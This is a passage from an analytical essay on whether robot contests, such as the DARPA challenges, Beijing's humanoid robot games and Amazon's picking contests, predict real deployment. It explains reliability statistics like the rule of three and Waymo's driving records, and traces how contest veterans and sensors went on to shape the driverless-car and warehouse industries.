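
The trials predicted the order of the finals moderately well. For the twelve teams that competed in both, the rank correlation is about 0.6, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. IHMC and Tartan Rescue came second and third both times, while KAIST rose from joint ninth to first after rebuilding its robot. Neither ranking was very useful for predicting which companies would succeed, as SCHAFT and Valkyrie show.

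The finals accurately showed how far humanoids were from being useful in a disaster. The winning robot took 44 minutes to do work that would take a person two, even though its team had practised for the course and experts were operating it. Rescuers had good reason to keep buying tracked robots.

Nobody could predict from the scores when humanoid robots would arrive. Robohub reported that Gill Pratt expected the contest to bring forward advances that had seemed 10 to 15 years away. *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (Pellerin, 2015) reports that Jerry Pratt thought the contest might make humanoids arrive a decade sooner, but would not say when. Neither claim is easy to test, because nobody knows when humanoids would have arrived without the contest.

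The contest reproduced some of the obstacles that robots faced at Fukushima but left out others. DARPA was right to interrupt communications, because real rescue robots still depend on remote operators and the loss of the robot Quince had shown that the connection can fail. But the course had no radiation or narrow pipes, which caused much of the trouble at Fukushima. Falling, the problem most viewers remembered, mattered less there because the robots that did the work had no legs.

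## Do today's humanoid robot games say anything about factory work?

Eleven years after humanoids fell over in California, newer ones run faster than any person. Beijing held half-marathons for them in April 2025 and April 2026, and the World Humanoid Robot Games in August of both years. Some of the companies that enter also supply humanoids to factories, so their competition results can already be compared with a small record of deployments.

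### The races

Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, won the 2025 half-marathon in about 2 hours and 40 minutes, with three stops to change batteries. A year later Lightning, built by the phone company Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that Lightning navigated by itself.

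The games grew from 280 teams and 26 events in 2025 to 666 teams and 51 events in 2026. Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026) gives the best results from both years, to which the table adds the half-marathons:

| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Human world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
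| 1,500 metres | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 |
| Half-marathon | about 2:40:00 | 50:26 | 57:20 |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | no current event |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | no current event |

The winning times in the races fell by 57% to 69% in a single year. A referee who worked at both games told Global Times that the robots' high jump had gone from less than one metre to more than three. The 2026 long jump of 7.97 metres is also genuine, but it isn't comparable with the 1.25 metres from 2025 listed beside it in *人形机器人运动会到底比什么？* (2026), by the state broadcaster CCTV (央视新闻), because the 2025 figure is for a standing jump. The long jump was a new event in 2026.

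The 666 teams used far fewer than 666 robot designs. In the 400-metre final for large robots, three of the four teams ran Honor's Lightning and the fourth ran Tiangong Ultra, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). A manager at X-Humanoid told the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) that the company and its partners fielded more than 60 teams with nearly 200 robots (*“天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录*, 2026).

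### Stopping and obstacles

The robot sprinters had trouble stopping. AsiaOne's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) describes them slamming into a thick mat that organisers had placed several metres beyond the finish line. One hit the wall hard enough to throw sparks. In *百米快过博尔特，难逃“翻车”名场面，机器人离满分还有多远？* (2026), a developer at X-Humanoid told the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) that the wall was too close to the line and that the robots could slow down and stay upright in training.

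This explanation is probably at least partly right. A robot that covers 100 metres in 8.64 seconds averages 11.6 metres per second, or about 42 kilometres per hour. The distance it needs to stop is

*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is its speed and *a* is its deceleration. If its feet grip well enough to slow it at 9.8 metres per second squared, which is very hard braking, it still needs almost 7 metres. It needs more if it crosses the line above its average speed, which is likely. The crashes are therefore weak evidence of poor control. But a factory manager would want to know how quickly a robot can stop near people, and a sprint does not measure that.

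Obstacles slowed the robots much more than they would slow a person. X-Humanoid's smaller robot, Tiangong Omni, won its 400-metre race in 45.66 seconds. The same team won the 400-metre obstacle race in 4 minutes and 11.44 seconds, according to *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026). (Global Times later gave the same time for the winning relay team, probably by mistake.) Robots lost their balance on consecutive slopes, while weaving between poles and in crawling tunnels. Only one team completed the relay, which required passing a baton on a narrow track, and reached the final.

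Humanoids have become better at recovering from falls, though. During a tennis demonstration against the former professional Zheng Jie, a humanoid from the Chinese company Galbot fell, got up and kept playing. Only one robot in the 2015 DARPA finals could get up by itself.

### The work events

The 2026 games had 30 sports events and 21 "scenario" events, in which robots did jobs such as serving in a restaurant, charging cars and shelving library books. Over 40% of the events required full autonomy, according to Huawei, a technology partner of the games, cited by AsiaOne. The true share may be higher, because Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) reports that robots had to be autonomous in all track and other competitive events except the 100- and 400-metre obstacle races. If all 30 sports events count as competitive, 28 of the 51 events, or 55%, required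 autonomy.

Teams could use remote control in the scenario events, but it halved their score. In the household event, robots from 38 teams had to tidy a living room (75 points), fold clothes (100), and wash and hang laundry (125) in a real apartment, and pause when a parcel arrived. If a person intervened at any point, the judges treated the whole run as remote-controlled, according to *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026). A robot that did every task perfectly but needed help once would earn 150 points, the same as an autonomous robot that did half the work.

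The event closest to factory work was material loading and assembly, which the organisers based on an engine production line. *向上攀登、向下扎根！这届人形机器人运动会精彩纷呈* (China National Radio (中国之声), 2026) describes its three stages. The robot first carried four boxes from a trolley to shelves at different heights. It then picked boxed, bagged, loose and bundled parts and put each kind in its place on a rack. Finally, it took intake and exhaust valves from a box and inserted them into the matching holes in a cylinder head, which requires accuracy to within millimetres.

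In the restaurant event, a robot had to pick up a snack with tongs, put it in a microwave and turn the dial to five minutes. It lost points if it set the dial more than a minute off, or if it spilled too much of a drink. In the hotel event, robots had half an hour to deliver luggage, restock a room and make the bed.

The published results of these events are mostly lists of medals. Galbot won gold in the household, restaurant and retail events with robots running autonomously. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, won seven of the eight golds in the contests for robot hands. Few results show how much work the robots completed, but People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) reports that LinkerBot, the winner of the power tool event, drove 18 screws in five minutes without human help, or about one every 17 seconds.

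In the cable event, each robot had five minutes to plug in eight USB cables, which fit only one way up. Of 24 teams, 14 reached the final, according to a report on the heats from CCTV's website (央视网), *第二届世界人形机器人运动会线缆连接预赛完赛 14支队伍进入决赛* (2026). The report does not give the number of cables any robot connected. The chief referee noticed that some robots used one hand, which is slower, although the rules allowed two.

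A medal is of little use to a factory without a completion rate, because the best robot in a weak field might finish the whole job or only a third of it. Progress is also hard to measure without completion rates. The number of scenario events rose from 6 in 2025 to 21, and many of the tasks were new or longer, so there is nothing like race times to compare between years. The evidence that robots have improved more slowly at handling objects than at running comes mainly from their makers and from their performance in factories.

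Zhao Tongyang, the founder of the robot maker EngineAI, told Yicai that people can no longer outrun or outfight robots, but he gave the industry only 60 points out of 100. He said the missing 40 were for doing fine work consistently over long periods. An AgiBot engineer listed the typical failures in complex scenarios as interrupted actions, misidentified objects and failed grasps.

### Why running improved so fast

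Better hardware was one reason. Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at X-Humanoid, told People's Daily that his team's joints produced 300 newton-metres of torque in 2025 and that stronger joints have since spread through the industry. He also credited lighter materials and batteries that release energy faster. Tiangong Omni was much slower a month before the games. Its engineers then made it lighter and improved its cooling.

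The robots also learned their gait in simulation, over millions of iterations, Han said in an interview with Sun and Hua (孙 和 华, 2026), in *赛场照见人形机器人新跨越*. Training sometimes produced solutions that a person would not have chosen. Tiangong Omni became famous online for running with its arms in front of its face. This posture avoids swinging the arms quickly, which puts a heavy load on the shoulder motors and can overheat them.

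A running track is also a convenient place for a robot. In 2025 the Tiangong robots followed the painted lane lines. Han told the Beijing News (新京报) for *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026) that in 2026 they instead found their position on a map of the track, which let them run faster without leaving their lane. The track does not change between practice and the race, and the only measure of success is time, so a program can easily score millions of simulated attempts and keep what works.

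Handling objects has none of these advantages. Engineers can simulate a sprint with a good model of one robot and a flat floor, but to simulate laundry they would also need to model how each garment stretches, folds and slips. Wai-keung Fung, a roboticist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, points out in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that a shirt may be inside out or have a sleeve trapped under something else, and that lifting one corner moves the rest. Fung adds that engineers cannot simply copy a skill from one robot to another with different hands, joints and sensors.

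Stronger motors don't help much either. They make a robot faster around a track, but a robot holding a USB plug upside down needs better vision or touch.

The variety of objects may be the largest difficulty. Wang Xingxing, who founded Unitree, one of the biggest humanoid makers, told the 2026 World Robot Conference that robots with enough training data can succeed almost 100% of the time in controlled settings. Success can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change, which a sprint doesn't test because the course stays the same.

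### Where the robots go

The market research firm behind Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) estimates that makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Most did not go to factories. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown:

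| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% |
| Research and producing training data | 27% |
| Service and guiding visitors | about 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% |

Manufacturing and logistics together account for about 3,900 robots.

Other counts look very different. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a total of about 19,100 robots and describes over 70% of them as industrial and commercial. This breakdown may be compatible with Counterpoint's if "commercial" includes paid performances and guiding visitors, since Counterpoint's shares for everything except research and data add up to 70.3%. The total is harder to reconcile with a Chinese industry report that counted more than 40,000 robots from China alone. China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot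 shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) notes that the report did not disclose its counting method.

Even an accurate shipment count would not measure how many robots do useful work. Unitree shipped 5,511 humanoids in 2025 but booked sales of only 5,215, partly because some customers had not accepted theirs by the end of the year. Robots that produce training data may repeat factory tasks all day without making anything a customer buys.

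### How the robots do in factories

BMW is testing humanoids from the American company Figure at its plant in South Carolina, where they move parts from containers to trolleys. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* quotes Ulrich Wieland, a logistics executive at BMW, as saying that they are "still slower than humans". Figure reported in late 2025 that an earlier model had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at the plant in about 1,250 hours of running time. That is roughly 72 parts an hour, but judging that rate requires knowing how fast people did the same job.

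Unitree began working with car factories in 2024. According to Gasgoo, Wang Xingxing said the robots do only simple assembly, work less efficiently than people, and need retraining for each new task. His account is credible because he had an interest in saying the opposite while Unitree was preparing to go public.

UBTECH, another Chinese maker, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for about 820 million yuan, including services. Its Walker S robots have sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines. China Economic Net gives no speeds or error rates for this work, and Agility's count of the totes its Digit robots have moved for GXO doesn't include them either.

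The best results come from makers that have picked one narrow task. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) collects several:

- PIABOT Robotics says its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial at an electronics factory without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds.
- On a line that makes seat-belt parts, a G2 tapped holes in as little as 12.9 seconds per cycle, where a worker had taken about 18.
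- Aitu, a sewing technology company, says its robots separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time, for one type of product and one type of fabric. It estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months.

These figures suggest humanoids can match or beat people at some jobs. But they come from the makers, and the seat-belt comparison sets the robot's best time against a worker's usual one. A job that repeats every 13 seconds with identical parts is also the kind ordinary industrial robots have done for decades. Ben Armstrong, who directs a research centre on industry at MIT, told The New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem".

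Even less information is available about uptime and human help. The eight-hour trial is the longest continuous run that Xinhua describes, and neither Xinhua nor Carscoops reports how many times people had to step in. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, said the robots perform single processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people. Battery life may be another limit. TianYi 2.0, the robot that X-Humanoid entered in the scenario events, runs for a little over two hours on a charge, so a full shift would require several charges or battery changes.

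The company that won the sprints with a legged robot chose a wheeled one, TianYi 2.0, for work. KAIST's winning robot in 2015 also rolled wherever the ground was flat. GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, has said that hands are useful in a factory but that "it's not clear that legs are". If he is right, even a perfect test of running would be irrelevant to many factory jobs.

### The case for the games

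The organisers argue that the work events already provide evidence about real jobs. Beijing officials asked people in retail, park inspection and emergency rescue what they needed before designing the tasks. Liu Weiliang, a deputy head of the city's economy and information technology bureau, told Xinhua that each completed task is effectively a trial run and that contest performance is evidence of commercial viability. The bureau's head, Jiang Guangzhi, expects many of the contest rules to become technical standards.

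Liu is right that a robot making a bed in a working hotel demonstrates more than one doing so in a laboratory. But commercial viability depends on cost and on the robot's performance over months, and a thirty-minute run provides no direct evidence about either.

Supporters of the races argue that they improve the hardware. Zhou Changjiu, president of RoboCup's Asia-Pacific federation, told Global Times that a marathon tests endurance, batteries and heat management, all of which would matter to a robot working on a farm. This is plausible, since overheating joints and weak batteries would also be problems for a factory robot, and a race exposes them quickly. X-Humanoid also says it has used technology from the games elsewhere, for example in a system that checks infrared thermometers more than six times as efficiently as before, but it is unclear how much racing contributed to that system.

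Yu Chao, the chief executive of Lumos Robotics, accepts that the games can improve hardware and showcase the industry, but told AsiaOne that "simply running and jumping does not improve efficiency". Yu has the stronger case on factory work, because when the makers describe what holds their robots back, they mention unfamiliar objects, delicate materials and retraining much more than how fast the robots walk or run.

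Medals and shipments partly agree. AgiBot finished first in the medal table and also shipped the most humanoids, about 9,700 in the first half of 2026. Galbot, which won three work events, ranked third in shipments, while X-Humanoid and Honor, which dominated the races, were not in the top five. This is weak evidence that work events predict commercial success and races do not, because AgiBot and Galbot had shipped those robots before the games, and AgiBot sells many of its smaller humanoids for entertainment. The match may simply reflect company size, since a large company can afford to enter more events.

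### What is too recent to judge

The second games ended on 26 August 2026, so medallists have had little time to build a record in paid work. Several forecasts can soon be tested. UBTECH has raised its 2026 target for Walker S shipments to 5,000, and Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoids from all makers over the year, according to Yang (杨, 2026), in *2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. The Chinese government wants the capacity to deploy humanoids and similar robots on a scale of 10,000 by the end of December.

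Lou expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 proving that robots can do individual processes, then to begin using them on a larger scale, across several coordinated tasks, between 2028 and 2030. Wang thinks it could take as little as two to three years, or as long as ten, to develop a robot that can enter an unfamiliar place and complete about 80% of everyday tasks from simple instructions. None of these dates can be inferred from the race results. If the organisers repeat the 2026 work events in 2027 and publish how much of each task the robots complete, observers will be able to measure progress in handling objects as directly as progress in running.

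## How much can a short contest reveal about reliability?

Most of these contests scored each robot on one or two runs, which lasted from a few seconds to a few hours. A customer cares about how often the machine fails over thousands of repetitions. Simple probability shows that a short run can reveal surprisingly little about that.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a robot fails with probability *p* each time it attempts a task, and that the attempts are independent, so that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. Its chance of completing *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An observer who has just watched *n* clean attempts can ask how high *p* could be before such a streak became very unlikely. Statisticians often take "very unlikely" to mean a chance of 5%, which gives

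(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

According to the rule of three, an observer who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read reports of complication-free operations. A hundred operations without complications are still compatible with a complication rate of 3%.

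The course of DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge was about 60 miles long. If each mile counts as a trial, one clean run rules out only failure rates above 3/60, or one per 20 miles. The table shows the chance of a clean run for cars of very different reliability. If failures happen at random at a steady average rate, this chance is exp(−60/*d*), where *d* is the average number of miles between failures.

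| Average distance between failures | Chance of a clean 60-mile run |
|---|---|
| 10 miles | 0.2% |
| 20 miles | 5% |
| 50 miles | 30% |
| 100 miles (McBride and colleagues' estimate for the racing cars) | 55% |
| 1,000 miles | 94% |
| 1 million miles (their rough estimate for human drivers) | 99.99% |

A clean run is strong evidence that a car does not fail every 10 miles, but it is almost useless for distinguishing a car that fails every 1,000 miles from one as reliable as a human driver.

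The rule of three gives an upper limit on risk, not a best guess, and that limit can be much too high when other evidence is available. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule puts the upper limit at 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and an analyst who expects the new one to be broadly similar can lower the limit to 0.11%. With robots, the other evidence often suggests a higher risk instead. If a team's machine has failed all week in practice, the team should still take those failures into account after one good run.

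### How many miles would be enough?

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, a US research institute, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would need to drive them 3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000), or about 275 million miles, without a death. That equals about 4.6 million perfect Urban Challenge runs in a row. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance.

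This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars do have fatal crashes, and their true death rate is 20% below the human one, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. If their rate is only 5% lower, they would need 215 billion miles. Less serious events are much easier to study because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

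The calculation also assumes that every mile is equally risky and that the human death rate is known and fixed. The human rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched people at the start of a long test might not match them at the end. The rate also covers every kind of US road and motor vehicle, including motorcycles, while a taxi company may operate only on city streets. The 95% confidence standard is a convention, and carmakers sometimes accept 50% for individual components, which would cut the requirement to about 64 million miles.

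Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Google had driven only 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Waymo now drives more than 4 million a week, according to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026). It must have passed the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation in July 2026. It drove most of those miles as a taxi service, so the evidence came largely from deployment rather than from testing before release. Passing 275 million miles also does not settle the question of deaths, because Waymo's roads are not a sample of all US roads and the calculation allows no deaths.

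The rule also implies that a record with no failures becomes convincing once the benchmark would have produced about three failures. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles by its June 2026 update, and it estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. A record with no such crashes would have been weak evidence that Waymo prevents them, because a driver of human ability would have a 30% chance of achieving it. Waymo could show a statistically significant improvement in Atlanta only for more common kinds of crash.

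### How small failure rates add up

Many jobs consist of a series of steps that all have to go right. Team Delft's robot, which won Amazon's 2016 contest, failed on 17% of the items in its two winning runs. If each item independently has an 83% chance of success, the chance of completing a 12-item order without error is

0.83¹² ≈ 0.11

or 11%. To complete nine orders in ten, the robot would have to fail on fewer than one item in 114. This is why a score that looks respectable in a contest can be hopeless in a warehouse, and why some tests of AI models count a task as solved only if the model succeeds on every one of several tries.

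The 11% is only a rough guide, because the robot failed much more often in picking (25% of items) than in stowing (8%). At those rates it would complete 3% of 12-item picking orders and 35% of 12-item stowing orders, an average of 19%. When failures are concentrated in the hard jobs, the robot completes more of the easy ones without error than the overall failure rate suggests.

Retries can help a great deal, but only if the second attempt has a fair chance of success. A robot that fails on 43% of attempts, as Team Delft's did, would miss only 8% of items if it had three independent tries at each. However, Hernandez and colleagues report that items in a crowded bin sometimes blocked one another so that the robot could not pick any of them, and trying again does little in that situation.

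Estimates for a series of steps can also be too pessimistic. Suppose a robot has packed 100 orders of 12 different products without a failure. Applied to whole orders, the rule of three gives a minimum success rate of about 97%. Applied to each product separately, it gives a maximum failure rate of 3%, and if the robot failed that often on all 12 products, it might complete only 69% of orders. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against combining maximum rates in this way, because they are very unlikely to all be true at once.

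### Would a 2026 taxi win the 2007 race?

Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, the same rate as in the previous quarter. That is an average of 0.29 stops per 60 miles. If the stops fall at random, a car has about a 75% chance (exp(−0.29)) of driving 60 miles without one.

A racing car that failed on average once per 100 miles would have a 55% chance of finishing a 60-mile run unaided. The modern taxi is only about 1.4 times as likely to finish, and even a car that never failed would be only 1.8 times as likely. Seeing an unidentified car complete one such run would therefore give an observer little idea which kind of car it was. Ten clean runs in a row would be much better evidence against the racing car, which would achieve them about once in 400 tries. But the taxi would also fail to complete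 all ten 95% of the time.

This comparison is unfair to the taxi, because a remote stop is usually much less serious than a failure in the race. Most stopped taxis drive on after a remote worker answers a question, whereas in 2007 a car that could not continue alone lost its clean run and often its place in the race. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a "stoppage event" as one in which a car has stopped, cannot proceed without outside help, and stays there for at least 30 seconds for fleet totals or two minutes for detailed incident reports. Waiting at a red light or picking up a passenger doesn't count. Hubbard does not specify which threshold the published count uses.

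Boss's performance during the race distinguishes it from Waymo's cars better than whether it finished. If Boss had made a remote stop each of the three times its builders thought human help would have saved time, its rate would have been 50 per 1,000 miles, about ten times Waymo's. Three events is a very small sample, but a car with Waymo's rate would have that many in 60 miles only about 0.3% of the time.

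### The best robot on the day

All of this applies to a car or robot picked before the run, but reporters and customers usually look at the winner, which they pick afterwards because it did well.

Suppose ten identical robots each attempt ten tasks, with a 50% chance of completing each one. Each robot will complete five tasks on average, but the best score among the ten will average 7.4, and there is a 43% chance that at least one robot will complete eight or more. The winner may seem more reliable than the others, but if it repeats the contest, it will complete five tasks on average, as they will.

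Robots differ in ability, so a winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. The Berlin robot that won Amazon's 2015 contest was clearly good, but its winning score was about a quarter higher than its average in later runs. Luck matters most when the leaders are close. In the 2016 picking task, Team Delft and the Japanese company PFN tied on 105 points, and Delft won because its robot made its first pick after 30 seconds, while PFN's took 67. The third-placed team was eight points behind, less than the value of a single item.

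The Urban Challenge has the same problem. If all eleven cars in the final had been equally good and had failed once every 50 miles, each would have had a 30% chance of a clean run, and 3.3 of them would have managed one on average, close to the three that did. So the number of finishers alone is no evidence that the winners were more reliable than the rest. Better evidence is that Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had also taken the top two places in 2005. Applying the rule of three to the combined 180 clean miles of the three unaided finishers would also be wrong, because it ignores the eight cars that failed.

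Rules that count only a team's better run, as in the 2015 DARPA finals, add to the bias. A robot that completes a course half the time has a 75% chance of completing it at least once in two runs.

### When the trials are not independent

The rule of three requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook. Robot trials often violate both conditions.

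A car racing inside one air base drives many of the same streets repeatedly. If it handles a junction correctly, it will probably do so on the next lap too, so 60 miles may amount to far fewer than 60 separate trials. If the course contains only 30 distinct situations, a clean run shows that the car would fail in no more than about 10% of new situations of the same kind, and it provides no evidence about other kinds.

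Cars in a fleet can also fail together. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. At the ordinary rate of 4.9 such stops per 1,000 miles, the cars would have had to drive almost 400 miles each in those eleven hours to make that many. Not every stop involved a dark traffic light, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. But one stop could cause another, because the cars all ran similar software and relied on the same remote staff, and some blocked others, as Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed.

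The 75% chance of an unaided 60-mile drive is an average over many ordinary days and a few terrible ones. Even extensive testing on ordinary days might never reveal what happens on the terrible ones. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that it had introduced the requests for confirmation early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. By the time of this power cut, the company had logged more than 100 million driverless miles, but both the fleet and the outage were larger than before.

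A good average safety record can also fail to carry over to a new kind of road. On 17 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety (2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Sataua (2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) reported that the problem was a series of incidents in construction zones. The company's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so the ban does not contradict it. But hundreds of millions of miles of driving, mostly on city streets, had not shown that the cars could handle freeway roadworks, and a 60-mile race could not have shown it either.

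## Did the contests predict deployment or help to cause it?

Google began its driverless car project in 2009, two years after the Urban Challenge, with engineers from the top teams. If those engineers are part of the reason Google's cars carry passengers today, the race helped to create the industry it appears to have predicted, which makes its record as a forecast hard to judge.

A contest's scores are useful as a forecast if good scores tend to precede deployment and bad ones don't. The contest helped to cause deployment if deployment came sooner, or spread further, than it would have without the contest. A contest can do either without the other. The failures in the 2004 desert race gave observers good reason to think that driverless cars were far away, but the desert races also drew in people who later built the industry.

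### The engineers

Google's announcement of the project in October 2010, quoted in *What Google's driving at*, said that its team included "some of the very best engineers from the DARPA Challenges". Carnegie Mellon University (2010) put the team at about 15 people and counted eight with ties to the university. The eight include anyone with a past or present link, such as a 1995 computer science graduate, so the figure doesn't show how many had taken part in the races. But the project's leaders did come from the races. Sebastian Thrun, who headed it, had led Stanford's team. Dmitri Dolgov, now Waymo's co-chief executive, worked on Stanford's Urban Challenge team before he helped to found the project, according to the company's profile of him, *Dmitri Dolgov*.

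Other veterans started rival companies. Chris Urmson, who had worked on Boss and then at Google, co-founded the self-driving company Aurora in 2017, according to Aurora's *Chris Urmson*. Shift Magazine (2019) lists Jesse Levinson, a co-founder of Zoox who had developed algorithms for Stanford's 2007 car, and Edwin Olson of the shuttle company May Mobility, who had worked on MIT's car as a doctoral student. Published accounts of these links are not always reliable. R&D World, for example, credits Carnegie Mellon alumni with seeding Zoox, but Levinson came from Stanford's team.

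These careers show that people moved from the races into companies, but they don't show that those people would have done something else without the races. Dolgov had also worked on automated driving at Toyota. In the University of Michigan's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses “prescience and patience”* (2025), he discusses an equation, found in both his doctoral thesis and recent Waymo papers, for judging the long-term value of an action. The thesis was about how several agents make decisions under uncertainty, so at least some of what he brought to Waymo did not depend on a race.

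The years before DARPA's races are the nearest thing to a control group for judging whether the races helped to cause deployment. Urmson writes in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* that by 1997 a steering program based on machine learning, combined with an early radar, could drive vehicles for thousands of miles. After a successful demonstration that year, much of the on-road research faded. Funding shifted towards the military, and carmakers slowly commercialised driver assistance. DARPA revived the field in 2003 by announcing the races.

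This lull suggests that promising technology was not enough to produce driverless cars, and that the races changed what researchers worked on. Researchers had worked on autonomous driving since the 1980s, which counts against the larger claim in *Robots Assembling Machines* (von Drigalski, Schlette and colleagues, 2019) that the Urban Challenge "broadly established" it as a research discipline. Urmson isn't a neutral witness, since the races made his career, and nobody knows how long the lull would have lasted without them.

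### The spinning lidar

The clearest physical product of the races was a laser sensor built by David Hall, whose company, Velodyne Acoustics, made subwoofers. Its suppliers were moving to China, and he needed something new to build in his factory. According to a company history by Velodyne LiDAR, Hall decided in February 2005 to enter the second desert race and had a prototype sensor on his vehicle by September.

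The sensor was a spinning wheel two feet across that carried 64 lasers, according to Vision Systems Design's *Velodyne donates lidar and robotic artifacts to Smithsonian*. Many cars in the desert races had used lidars that scanned a single plane, and some teams tilted these back and forth to cover more of the scene. Hall's sensor swept all 64 beams around the car, and the commercial version took over a million distance measurements a second. His vehicle did not finish the race. He stopped competing and sold the sensor instead. In 2007 it was on five of the six cars that finished the Urban Challenge, including Boss. Google then put it on the roofs of its first self-driving cars.

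In LIDAR Magazine's *Industry Pioneers*, Hall dates his first work with lidar to "2004–2005", slightly earlier than the company history implies, and says that other entrants had the original idea. In both accounts, he developed the sensor for the race. His first customers included other competitors, so the race gave him a market as well as a reason to build it. Since others were already thinking about lidar, somebody would probably have made a similar sensor eventually, but the race brought it forward by an unknown number of years.

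Good hardware from a race did not by itself bring self-driving cars to market. Larger investments came only in 2016, nine years after the Urban Challenge, when Ford and the Chinese internet company Baidu each put $75 million into Velodyne. Hall told the magazine that he had expected self-driving cars to be further along by then, and that carmakers had been slow to commit.

### Companies from the picking contests

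The Amazon contests also produced companies, but most moved on to other work. Delft Robotics, a university spin-off, was part of the team that won in 2016. In inVISION's *Start-Up of the Month*, the company says its success with deep learning in the contest led it to stop building robots in 2017 and sell only vision software, under the name Fizyr. IO+'s *How Fizyr’s vision AI is automating the edge cases of logistics* (2026) gives a more practical reason: the team had learned that building and maintaining fleets of robots was a very different business from writing algorithms.

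Fizyr's software now handles parcels, checks peppers for bruises and sorts wooden pallets. Its engineers first trained the pallet system on official industry specifications with a 2% tolerance, and it failed completely. They then had an experienced pallet sorter called Arie stand beside them and correct the system's judgements. The contest had given Fizyr a method and a reputation, but its engineers still had to learn pallet sorting from him.

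Peter Yu was technical lead of the MIT-Princeton team, which won the stowing task in 2017, and co-founded XYZ Robotics the following April. He told The Robot Report that 30 seconds per pick was enough to win, but the logistics industry wanted three to five seconds. The company first sold systems for picking single items. Automated Warehouse's *XYZ Robotics automates inbound receiving from loose loads to organized pallets* describes a newer commercial product for a task the contest didn't test. Its robots unload cartons from shipping containers and stack them, at 300 cases an hour for one customer in California.

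The industry was also interested in picking before anyone had won a contest. At the time of the first one, The Robot Report noted that many companies already had their own software for this kind of task. Correll and colleagues list nine equipment makers, including ABB and Fanuc, that lent or supplied hardware to the teams. Amazon had a financial reason to automate picking with or without a contest. The contests probably trained some engineers and spread some methods, but the case that they caused companies to deploy warehouse robots is much weaker than the equivalent case for the driving races.

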